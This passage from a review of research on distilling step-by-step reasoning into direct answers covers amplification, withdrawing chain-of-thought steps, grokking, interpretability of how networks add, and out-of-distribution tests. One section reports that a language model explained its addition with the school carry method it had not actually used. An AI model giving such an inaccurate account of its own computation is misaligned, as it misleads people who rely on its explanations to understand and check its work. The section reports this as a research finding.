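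Mistakes can accumulate. If each copy is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the combined answer is right only about 90% of the time. In the experiments, the student was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. That system was slightly less accurate than the student was on questions one level easier.

A person would be too slow to coordinate millions of questions, so in the full method a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. This model produces most of the training data.

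AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, used a similar loop in 2017. A slow search through possible continuations found better moves than the network could suggest alone, the network learned to suggest those moves immediately, and the next search started from the improved network. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. Unlike a game, amplification has no rules that determine a winner, so the only standard for a good answer is the way the coordinator splits questions and combines results.

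### Five algorithmic tasks

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five tasks, with a short program as the coordinator. The last column of the table shows how many times they consulted this program during training.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where do up to 63 applications lead? | Halve the number of applications | 7,000 |
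| Assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by two others? | Find the values of the other two | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many links separate two points in a network? | Find the first point on the route, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
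| Labeled trees | What label belongs to the tree containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

The experiments also included a comparison network trained on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower to learn, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed only thousands of examples of how to split a question and no correct answers, whereas the comparison network needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is a reason to use amplification on problems that people can divide up but can't solve. These tasks were easy to divide, though, so the experiments don't show that people could divide a messy real problem.

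The student could not have succeeded by memorizing answers. Most questions came with a new, randomly generated permutation or network, and there are more than 10^89 permutations of 64 numbers. The student must have learned something that works on new problems, at least up to the sizes used in both training and testing.

The student doesn't split questions or consult copies of itself, so it probably hasn't learned the coordinator's procedure. Christiano and colleagues describe the splitting as "discarded as an artifact of training" and expect the student to find its own method, perhaps one that treats the problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage, because solving the parts separately can be inefficient. It also means that we can infer little from the teacher's procedure about how the student will handle an unfamiliar question.

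### Answers or steps

Training a student on questions and answers resembles storing instances, as when Logan and Klapp had people learn alphabet facts by rote, without counting. Training a student on the steps and then withdrawing them is more like compilation, because the learner starts with an explicit procedure and gradually does without parts of it.

Neither theory closely matches distillation. A network has no separate traces like those in Logan's theory. Every training example adjusts the same numerical weights, so learning one answer can change others.

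Production compilation merges particular rules. Trainers who withdraw a step only delete some text from the training examples, and the network may learn to do without it in some way other than merging the old steps. Compilation also leaves the old rules in place, whereas retraining a network can overwrite its earlier abilities.

### Training on answers alone

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a language model can perform when trained on answers alone. As the teacher, Llama-2-70B-chat produced answers using a slow method that involved writing intermediate text. The researchers then discarded this text and trained the same model, as the student, to give the final answers directly.

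| Task | Direct answers before | Slow method | Direct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answering questions that include a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging which of two replies is better (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Grade-school math problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

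The judging task is the closest to amplification. The model lists criteria for a good reply, judges the two replies on each criterion separately, and averages the scores. This procedure used about 2,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per comparison, while the student used four.

The student did better than its teacher on three of the tasks, which was possible because Yu and colleagues trained it on filtered answers rather than on everything the teacher produced. For the judging task, they ran each comparison twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and kept it only if the same reply won both times. The teacher changed its verdict with the order in 30.4% of cases, compared with 12.2% for the student.

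For the last-letter task, they kept the most common answer from eight attempts. Without this filter, the student scored 87.5%. But when they trained the model on filtered versions of its own direct answers, without the slow method, its score rose from 30% to 69.5%. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the slow method. The model may already have been able to pick out letters and mainly needed to learn what the task required.

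Distillation failed completely on the GSM8K math problems. The training data had only 7,461 questions, and the teacher's answers to about 43% of them were wrong. The problems also require several calculations in a row, and the student had to do them all before producing its answer.

Distilling debates between models runs into a similar difficulty. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had several copies of a model discuss each problem and correct one another, then trained a single model on the results. In a pilot study, training on the final answers alone tended to fit the particular tasks and generalize poorly. They therefore trained the student on the reasoning from the debates, and it improved by an average of 4.8%, nearly matching the debate's performance. The student is faster than the debate because it writes a single chain of thought instead of a long discussion, but it still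 doesn't answer directly.

### Withdrawing the steps

Multiplication allows a cleaner comparison, because trainers can generate as many correct problems and steps as they need. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained a small language model, GPT-2 Small, to write out long multiplication. For 12 × 34, it wrote 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. (The digits were in reverse order, so that the model could start with the units, as people do.)

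They then deleted the steps from the training examples, starting at the beginning. The model first learned to do without the first digit of the 48, then without the second, then without the plus sign, and so on until only the problem and the answer remained. An earlier method, described in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), instead trained a network to predict the internal states of a teacher that wrote its steps. The table shows how often GPT-2 Small got the entire product right:

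| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 7 × 7 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Predicting a teacher's internal states | 97% | 10% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Steps, gradually withdrawn | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Steps, still written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At multiplying nine-digit numbers, the model that no longer wrote its steps was 11 times as fast as the one that did. It can't have been recalling products, because the training set contained only 808,000 problems, about 1% of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and practically none of the pairs of nine-digit numbers.

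Adapting the answer to a similar problem would not work either, because a small change to one number can change many of the product's middle digits. For example, 8,331 × 5,015 is 41,779,965, while 8,331 × 5,016 is 41,788,296, which differs in five of its eight digits. In Sugar Factory, by contrast, a player can borrow a move from a similar case because similar situations have similar solutions.

Withdrawal was easy to get wrong. Deleting eight tokens in each pass through the training data worked, but deleting 16 did not. Deleting from the end of the steps was much less successful than deleting from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspected this was because the later steps depend on the earlier ones and leave the network less room to do the work before it has to answer. Two training runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random starting conditions, yet one succeeded and the other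 failed.

GPT-2 Small could not handle 11-digit numbers with all the steps removed. With only some removed, it was right more than 70% of the time and four times as fast as with the full steps. Similarly, a person whose skill is only partly compiled would take fewer steps than a beginner but more than an expert.

The same method helped with the math problems on which Yu and colleagues had failed. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 38% after training on answers alone, 51% after training that withdrew the steps, and 68% when it could write the steps out. Phi-3 gained almost nothing from the method. It solved 28% after training on answers alone and 31% after the steps were withdrawn, but 74% when it could write them out.

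Mistral's 38% is also a reason to doubt that Yu and colleagues failed only because they withheld the steps. Mistral is a tenth the size of their model, but it trained on about 378,000 problems instead of 7,461. More and better training answers might have improved their results a great deal.

Networks can learn even multiplication from answers alone. Deng and colleagues mention a network with two billion weights that reached 90% accuracy multiplying five-digit numbers without seeing any steps. In another project, GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer problems. Easy problems may help much as steps do, by giving the network part of the method to build on.

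### Inside a network that multiplies

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, wanted to know what the withdrawn steps had left behind. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes text in a series of layers. They trained one with only two layers on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers:

| Training | Products entirely correct |
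|---|---|
| Answers only | About 1% |
| Steps, gradually withdrawn | 100% |
| Answers plus a running total | 99% |

The network trained on answers alone also got only about 1% of its training problems right. It had neither learned to multiply nor memorized the products it had seen, although it got about 81% of the individual digits right. Neither more training nor a 12-layer network helped. Training a network on questions and answers doesn't guarantee that it will store them as instances, although the training may resemble storing instances.

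The digits it missed explain much of the failure. Take 8,331 × 5,015 again. To find the thousands digit, we multiply every pair of digits whose product counts in thousands and add the results:

(1 × 5) + (3 × 0) + (3 × 1) + (8 × 5) = 48

Adding the 1 carried from the hundreds gives a running total of 49, so we write 9 and carry 4. Because of the carrying, this digit depends on ten pairs, while the units digit depends on only one. The network quickly learned the first digit of the product and the last two, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four in between. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had become stuck at weights where small adjustments no longer reduced the remaining errors, and that the network had not learned to connect the middle digits with all the digits they depend on.

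The successful network had made these connections. A transformer moves information between positions in a text with components called attention heads. In the first layer, each head picked out a pair of digits, one from each number, and stored information about the pair for later. When the network reached an answer digit, heads in the second layer looked back at the places that held the pairs it needed. For the hundreds digit of our example, these include 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0. Bai and colleagues could also estimate the running total from the network's internal state, much more accurately than they could in the network that failed. (It represented the ten digits by combinations of waves, a code that also turns up in networks that add.)

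This is good evidence that the network had learned a procedure, but it doesn't seem to be the one in its training data. The written steps multiplied the whole first number by each digit of the second and added up the rows. The attention patterns suggest that the network instead collects the pairs of digits that contribute to each column of the answer. If so, removing the written steps led the network to a different procedure that gives the same products, rather than to a silent version of the old one.

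To test this explanation, Bai and colleagues trained another network on answers alone, but also required its second layer to predict the running total for each digit, such as 49 for the thousands. With this addition, the network reached 99% accuracy. They present this as success without a chain of thought. The text the network saw did not include one, but the running total is an intermediate result, so the network still had help with the steps.

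*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighboring information, and a network with 321 adjustable weights is enough. This is a good reason not to treat multiplication as inherently hard for networks. But someone has to know the right layout in advance, and a student that learns from text isn't given it.

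### Silent steps or shortcuts

A network that no longer writes out its steps might still carry them out internally, layer by layer. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this with counters that wrap around like a clock. A counter with seven positions starts at some number and adds a series of numbers, going from 6 back to 0. The network had to give the counter's position after 15, 20 or 25 additions.

Networks trained only on the final position failed, while those that wrote down every intermediate position succeeded. Many of the latter still succeeded after the trainers removed all the intermediate positions. A network making 25 additions one at a time should need about 25 layers, but four were often enough, and some networks needed only one. For about the same total number of weights, making the layers wider helped more than adding layers.

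The networks probably did much of the work in parallel. One way to add 25 numbers is to add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, which takes five rounds instead of 24 successive additions. The comparison with compilation fails most clearly here, because ACT-R can't compile a rule that adds any three numbers in one step, but a network can learn to combine many numbers at once, including combinations that weren't in its training data.

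Networks had more trouble with counters that had a prime number of positions, such as 11 or 13, than with counters that had 14, 15 or 16. A 15-position counter can be split into a three-position counter and a five-position counter, which together identify the position, but a 13-position counter can't be split this way. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a network can represent the divisible counters more compactly, and they suggest that this makes those counters easier to learn. If they are right, how easily a network can do without the steps depends on whether the task has a good shortcut, as well as on the number of steps.

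They also proved that a simplified network can learn the parity task in this way. The network receives a string of 0s and 1s and must output whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd, but it isn't given those positions. Each step records whether the count so far is odd or even, so if the relevant digits are 1, 1, 0 and 1, the steps are "odd, even, even, odd". Learning parity from the final answers alone is believed to be computationally hard when many positions count, because getting some of them right gives no signal that the network is close. With the steps, the network can learn one position at a time. After the trainers remove the steps, it gives the correct answer directly for every possible string. A network may therefore need steps to learn a task that it can later do without them.

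The guarantee depends on a network designed to suit parity. In the counter experiments, accuracy on inputs from a different distribution fell as the steps were removed, so those networks had not fully internalized the original procedure.

As an alternative to gradual withdrawal, Tsilivis and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of examples with all, some or none of the steps, and gave them the intended length of each response. The same network could then answer directly or write out every step. This is closer to both psychological theories, in which the slow method stays available after practice.

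### Reasoning without words

Some newer methods keep a series of steps but don't put them into words. Coconut feeds the network's internal state after one step into the next, and training gradually replaces written steps with these hidden ones. CODI uses a fixed number of hidden steps from the start and trains the network to match a version of itself that writes its reasoning.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested whether such networks really follow the steps. Each problem described a set of one-way links and asked which of two destinations could be reached from a starting point. They then changed a link so that the other destination became the right answer. A network that traces the route should change its answer too. Among the problems that networks had originally solved, they followed the change this often:

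| Training | Answer changed correctly |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 72.5% |
| Coconut | 16.6% |
| CODI | 3.8% |
| Answers only | 0.3% |

Coconut had the highest accuracy of the four on the original problems. During part of its training, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of changes it followed fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Judged by accuracy alone, it would have seemed to be getting better at tracing routes.

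In a separate check late in training, accuracy was about 97% after edits that left the answer the same and 21% after edits that changed it, so unfamiliar wording doesn't explain the failures. The networks seem to have relied on something that usually goes along with the right destination but doesn't depend on the route.

For Coconut, the loss came when hidden steps replaced the last written steps. When Jin and colleagues delayed that point, the loss also came later, which suggests that the change in training caused it. One possible reason is that the network no longer had guidance about individual steps. *SIM-CoT* (2025) distinguishes methods by this kind of guidance. Coconut trains hidden steps through the final answer, CODI through the reasoning as a whole, and SIM-CoT through each step. When Jin and colleagues added guidance for each hidden step, Coconut followed more of the changes late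 in training.

Hidden steps sometimes keep their influence. Jin and colleagues also trained Coconut on two versions of the same grade-school math problems and replaced its hidden states with random noise. As training went on, the noise changed fewer of the network's answers when it only had to choose between two, but more when it had to produce the number itself. Coconut did better than written steps on the two-choice version and worse on the open one. Choosing between two answers may allow a shortcut that doesn't help in working out a number.

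## Networks that learn to add: lookup, rules of thumb or an algorithm

A student network's score on unseen problems measures how far its learning extends, but not how it gets its answers. Psychologists have to infer a person's method from response times, errors and brain scans, whereas researchers studying a network can record every number it computes and change any of them. Network researchers have done this most thoroughly for addition, mainly in networks that give the sum directly, as a distilled student does.

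### How to read a method from a network

A trained network's weights stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input, and they are unrelated to activation in ACT-R. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers. To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers can run the network on thousands of sums and look for a pattern, such as a high activation whenever the total is even. They can also train a probe, a simple formula, to predict something such as the total from many activations at once.

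A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, so researchers also change the activations directly. In ablation, they set some activations to zero or to their average and see which answers go wrong. In activation patching, they copy activations from one problem into another. Suppose a network is working on 226 - 68, and researchers swap in one layer's activations from 21 + 17. If the answer moves from 158 toward 38, the network was using that layer to get its answer. In the strictest tests, researchers predict the exact new answer.

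### Memorizing first

The easiest networks to interpret are small ones trained on a single operation. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of an operation's table and tested them on the missing entries. One table was for division modulo 97, where counting returns to 0 after 96. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they could not use its digits.

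A network trained on half of the division table got nearly all of those problems right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed little sign of learning until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of the problems right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization grokking.

The delay is longest when the training data are barely sufficient. In a task that combined permutations of five objects, networks trained on 25% to 30% of the table took 40% to 50% longer to generalize for each 1% of the data removed. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen problems rose more or less together. For one complicated operation, x³ + xy² + y, the networks memorized their training problems but did not generalize in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

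### Adding with clocks

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. The network had a single layer and added numbers on a counter with 113 positions, where 55 + 71 = 126 wraps around to 13. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network treats each number as the position of a hand on a clock, and uses several clocks that run at different speeds. On the clock with speed 14, each unit moves the hand 14 positions out of 113. The calculation for 55 + 71 on this clock goes as follows:

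1. The number 55 moves the hand 14 × 55 = 770 positions, which is six full turns and 92 positions. The number 71 leaves it at 90.
2. Adding the two turns gives 92 + 90 = 182, which is one full turn and 69 positions.
3. The network compares this with where each possible answer would put the hand. The answer 13 gives 14 × 13 = 182, which is also position 69, so it matches.

The network represents a hand's position by its sine and cosine, because it can then add two turns by multiplication and subtraction:

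cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y - sin x × sin y

The score for each possible answer c on a clock with speed k is

cos(2πk(a + b - c) / 113)

This is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. A single clock gives some wrong answers almost the same score, so the network adds up the scores from five clocks. If all five count equally, three of the possible answers to 55 + 71 score as follows:

| Possible answer | Speed 14 | Speed 35 | Speed 41 | Speed 42 | Speed 52 | Total |
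|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | -0.37 | -0.65 | -0.69 | -0.97 | -1.97 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | -0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 29, far below the correct answer. Nobody had taught the network this method or given it the rules of addition.

The evidence for the clocks is unusually strong. Removing any one of the five speeds from the network's output made it much worse. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five speeds, the network's error fell by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with values from their formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

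Individual neurons are less exact than the whole method. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that each neuron in similar networks settles on one speed, which depends on its random starting weights. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but the errors cancel out when the network adds up the signals, much as in a majority vote.

### Why the procedure came second

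Nanda and colleagues then traced how the clocks had developed. The network memorized its training pairs during its first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. But removing the five clock speeds from its output hurt its performance on the training pairs more and more, so it was already coming to depend on the clocks. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only after that, as the memorized answers faded.

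A transfer test after 9,000 passes would have indicated that this network had memorized its answers. That result would have fairly described the network's ability at the time but poorly predicted its behavior soon afterward.

In Logan's account the order is reversed, and people start with a general procedure and then build up memories. One likely reason for the difference is that Logan's participants could already count, whereas the network started with random weights and no procedure. The training also included weight decay, which keeps shrinking every weight toward zero. This favors solutions that need less total weight, and a few clocks need less than thousands of separate answers. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalize late in this way without weight decay or something similar.

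*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a theory by Varma and colleagues in which a memorizing mechanism and a general one compete, and weight decay favors the more efficient one. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when trained further on too little data. Memorizing is more efficient when there are few answers to store. Taatgen and Wallach made a similar argument about people, expecting them to rely on stored cases when few cases are possible.

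Whether a network memorizes first depends on how its training is set up, including how large its weights are at the start. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from tasks like modular addition.

### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four of them in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), including two sizes of Llama 3, on problems such as 226 - 68. Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the problem, where neurons in the later layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

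Many of these neurons follow a simple rule of thumb. One responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. For 226 - 68, many neurons each make 158 a little more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer, though no single neuron identifies it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

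They tested the idea by disabling all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy on problems covered by the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell by less on other problems. The remaining accuracy makes sense if several rules support each problem. The problems that a model got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons than those it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. They occurred because the applicable neurons gave the correct answer less support in total.

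Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to some rule. The standard was fairly loose, because the problems that activated a neuron most had to overlap by only 60% with those the rule covered. The researchers also chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons.

In one model, Pythia-6.9B, they traced the rules back through training and found that the rules had built up gradually. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, the way the clocks had in the small network. But their analysis began at the first saved version that was already good at arithmetic, so it would have missed any earlier method that had disappeared by then.

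### Clocks in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied nearly the same models and found an algorithm. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98%.

The models represent a number partly by its size along a line and partly by its position on clocks that go around once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 units. The 2-unit clock distinguishes odd from even, and the 10-unit clock gives the last digit. Together, the line and the clocks form a kind of helix. In GPT-J, early attention heads bring together the helices for the two numbers, middle layers build the helix for their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

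Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's activations for one of the numbers with values calculated from the helix. This had 86% of the effect of using the real activations, while a curve without clocks had only 37%. In another test, formulas for the important neurons performed about 75% as well as the neurons themselves. They could not isolate the step in which the model combines the two helices, and they acknowledge that the clocks may be only one of several methods the model uses.

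The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that favors totals ending in 5 follows a rule of thumb on its own, but it also forms a ten-position clock together with neurons that favor other last digits. The accounts differ in how much of the calculation they attribute to these clocks. Nikankin and colleagues consider the clocks part of a larger collection of rules, and other rules in that collection could account for the quarter of the performance that the formulas missed.

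In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that such neurons work together as a general procedure. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than using stored facts about months or moving around a 12-month clock.

To check this, the researchers copied activations from 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they copied activations from the question about August into a sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. This method often showed that the model had added correctly even when it got the month wrong. For example, it failed to name the month 20 months after October but had reached the right total, 30.

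Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer. They work in groups, each of which calculates the total on a clock of a different size. Disabling these neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86%. When the researchers disabled only the two neurons that distinguish odd from even, the model shifted toward neighboring answers, as we would expect if each clock rules out some candidates.

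The network uses the same neurons to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours, which is hard to explain as memory for particular problems. This sharing is a form of transfer, though only among problems that involve adding forward. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that require counting backward, such as which month came four months before July.

### A method the model doesn't describe

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate a total near 92. The other uses only their last digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the total ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports similar parts in Llama 3.1 8B, including neurons that track the last digit of the total.

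The path for last digits contains a lookup table of single-digit sums, which the model has memorized, as most people have. The model also uses this table in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. To predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, it has to add 36 to 1959, and the entry for 6 and 9 becomes active. When researchers replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A stored answer can therefore be part of a method that covers many new problems, much as a person who knows that 6 + 9 is 15 can use that fact in any long addition.

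When researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The trace of its calculation shows the two parallel paths instead. Nothing in the training required the explanation to match the calculation. The model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and it learned to add through adjustments to its weights that made correct answers more likely.

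Sugar Factory players also gave poor accounts of what they did, but they tended to leave things out, whereas the model described a complete and correct method that it had not used. A reader could mistake its explanation for evidence that it had learned the school procedure.

Steps that a model writes before its answer, by contrast, can affect the answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared three training stages of the language model Olmo 3 7B on sums of up to six digits. All three versions did better when given reasoning written by the final version. Blocking the final version's attention to its own statements about carrying changed its later predictions more than blocking its attention to randomly chosen statements.

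### Between a lookup table and the school method

A network can thus add correctly without memorizing sums or using the method that people teach. It may combine many rules of thumb that are unreliable on their own, or follow a procedure that it wasn't taught. Networks with matching outputs may follow different procedures, so the outputs don't reveal which one a network uses. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two procedures that small transformers use for modular addition. "Clock" adds the turns of the two hands, as in the example above, while "Pizza" starts from the point halfway between the hands.

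Small details of training can affect which method a network learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that whether a network trained only on addition develops clocks depends on how its trainers divide numbers into tokens. If each number is a single token, several methods work, and the result varies with the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general addition mechanism like Llama's gives us reason to trust the model on sums it has never seen, as long as that mechanism still controls the answer. The condition matters because most of the evidence comes from numbers up to 100, which these models read as single tokens. They split longer numbers into several tokens and have to carry from one to the next. In 77,778 + 22,222, the carry runs through every column, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of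 both numbers.

Small networks can learn to carry, though not always reliably. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer network works on the digits in parallel and uses different methods for different positions. The network also had high error on one rare kind of problem.

Much less is known about carrying in language models. Dalton could read the carries from Olmo's activations with probes, but he could not control them. He chose pairs of problems in which changing a carry should alter only one digit of the answer. With one method of intervention, the final version of the model gave the predicted answer for 8 of 64 pairs, and with activation patching it never did. He may have intervened in the wrong places, or the model may spread each carry over many activations. Dalton adds that no earlier study had found a representation that researchers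 could change to get both the digit and the carry right. A model may therefore add 3,648 and 5,977 by a different mechanism from the one that adds 36 and 59.

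## Distilled models on problems outside their training data

When researchers can't trace how a student network gets its answers, they can give it problems unlike those in its training data and study its mistakes. The mistakes should differ depending on whether the network retrieves exact instances, relies on similar instances, or applies compiled rules.

### What each account predicts

Suppose a student network has learned to answer alphabet problems directly. Its training covered the starting letters A to J and the addends 2 to 5, except for D + 3. The network has no slow method to go back to, and it always gives some answer.

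| Input | Correct answer | Exact instances | Similar instances | General compiled rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated: C + 3 | F | F | F | F |
| New, within the trained range: D + 3 | G | A guess | F or H, copied from a neighboring problem | G |
| Longer: C + 12 | O | A guess | H, copied from C + 5 | H, if the rule stops after five steps |
| Reversed: F - 3 | C | C if memories work both ways, otherwise a guess | C, or I, copied from F + 3 | I, from applying the forward rule |
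| Changed rule: C + 3, skipping vowels | G | F | F | F |

Some of these tests do not clearly distinguish between the accounts. A network that interpolates between F and H could answer D + 3 correctly without any rule. On C + 12, the answer H could be remembered or could come from a count that stopped too early, so the network's written steps, if it produces any, would help tell which. Every account also predicts the outdated answer F when the rule changes. We can distinguish the accounts by giving the network the new instruction on problems it never practiced. If it consistently gives the answers that were right under the old rule, it is probably still applying that rule, because it has no answers to these problems to remember.

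A narrow compiled rule, such as IF the problem is C + 3, THEN answer F, would behave like an exact instance on everything except the reversed problem.

### Longer problems and new combinations

In an early test of longer problems, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023, *Faith and Fate*) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, none larger than three digits by three or four digits by two. GPT-3 got nearly all the unseen problems of these sizes right, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out its steps didn't help with the larger problems. The results were the same for logic puzzles and for a task that involved choosing numbers from a list. The researchers also spent $50,000 on extra training to see whether GPT-3 would eventually grok multiplication, but it did not.

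They concluded that such models match pieces of a calculation to pieces they have seen before, and that transformers might be inherently limited on problems with many dependent steps. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. Deng and colleagues later trained a much smaller network to multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps, though they trained and tested it on numbers of the same length. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanity's First Exam* that by 2026 AI had contributed to computer-checked progress on famous mathematical problems. Such progress requires long chains of dependent steps.

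It is hard to tell which problems are new to a model trained on much of the internet, so Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch on an artificial task (*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*). Each problem consisted of four letters and two operations. "Shift" replaces every letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so that A becomes N, and "move" puts the first letter at the end. The networks had to write the result of the first operation and then the final answer.

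| Combinations in training | New combination | Written step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift–shift, shift–move, move–shift | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Shift–move, move–shift, move–move | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Shift–move | Move–shift | 0% | 100% |
| Move–shift | Shift–move | 0% | 100% |

The errors look like those of a learner who copies the most similar practiced case. One network, which had practiced only shift–move, received HUSP with the instruction to shift twice. It correctly shifted the letters to UHFC, but then moved the first letter to the end and answered HFCU. The correct answer was HUSP, because a second shift reverses the first.

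The 100% scores in the last two rows also come from networks using the practiced order instead of the one in the instruction. Shifting and moving give the same result in either order, so the answer was still right, and only the written step showed that a network had ignored the instruction.

Networks trained on four-letter problems solved none with two, three, five or six letters. Given five letters, one network answered with four. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on problems with two operations. Both then solved every problem with two operations, but almost none with three and none with one. The failure on one operation is the most revealing, because a model that carried out the operations one at a time could have stopped after the first.

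Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training data, but they trained their networks on extremely narrow data, with at most three combinations and usually a single length. Training on a single length gives a network little evidence that length can vary. Performance on other lengths improved when they prepared the training text in a way that exposed the networks to more lengths. The networks also learned a previously unseen combination quickly when it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

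They also offer a theorem, which in simplified form is

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × D + sampling error

Loss is a measure of error, B is the largest loss possible on one problem, and D measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). If the test contains only new combinations, D is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. A network that solved every new problem would also satisfy this limit, so the theorem is compatible with the failures but doesn't explain them.

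### Learning a procedure without the facts

Other student models have learned procedures that extend to new combinations. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) designed a task that separates the facts a student knows from its skill at combining them. They invented 25 operations, each defined by a random table that gives a digit for every pair of digits. Because the tables are random, a student can't infer one entry from the others and has to learn each one.

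The students began with 20 of the operations and could apply them in a chain, where each step uses the previous result. They could not yet solve "trees", which require working out separate branches and then combining them. Some students then learned from a teacher that could solve trees, and others from a teacher that could apply the five missing operations. Each student generated its own solutions, and training moved its probabilities for each token toward the teacher's.

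Across four models, students of the tree-solving teacher solved an average of 79% of trees whose shapes had appeared in neither their own training nor the teacher's. A comparison group, whose teacher had no extra skill, solved less than 1%. Students of the other teacher learned far less, correctly answering 13% of single questions about the missing operations and 0.5% of chains made from them.

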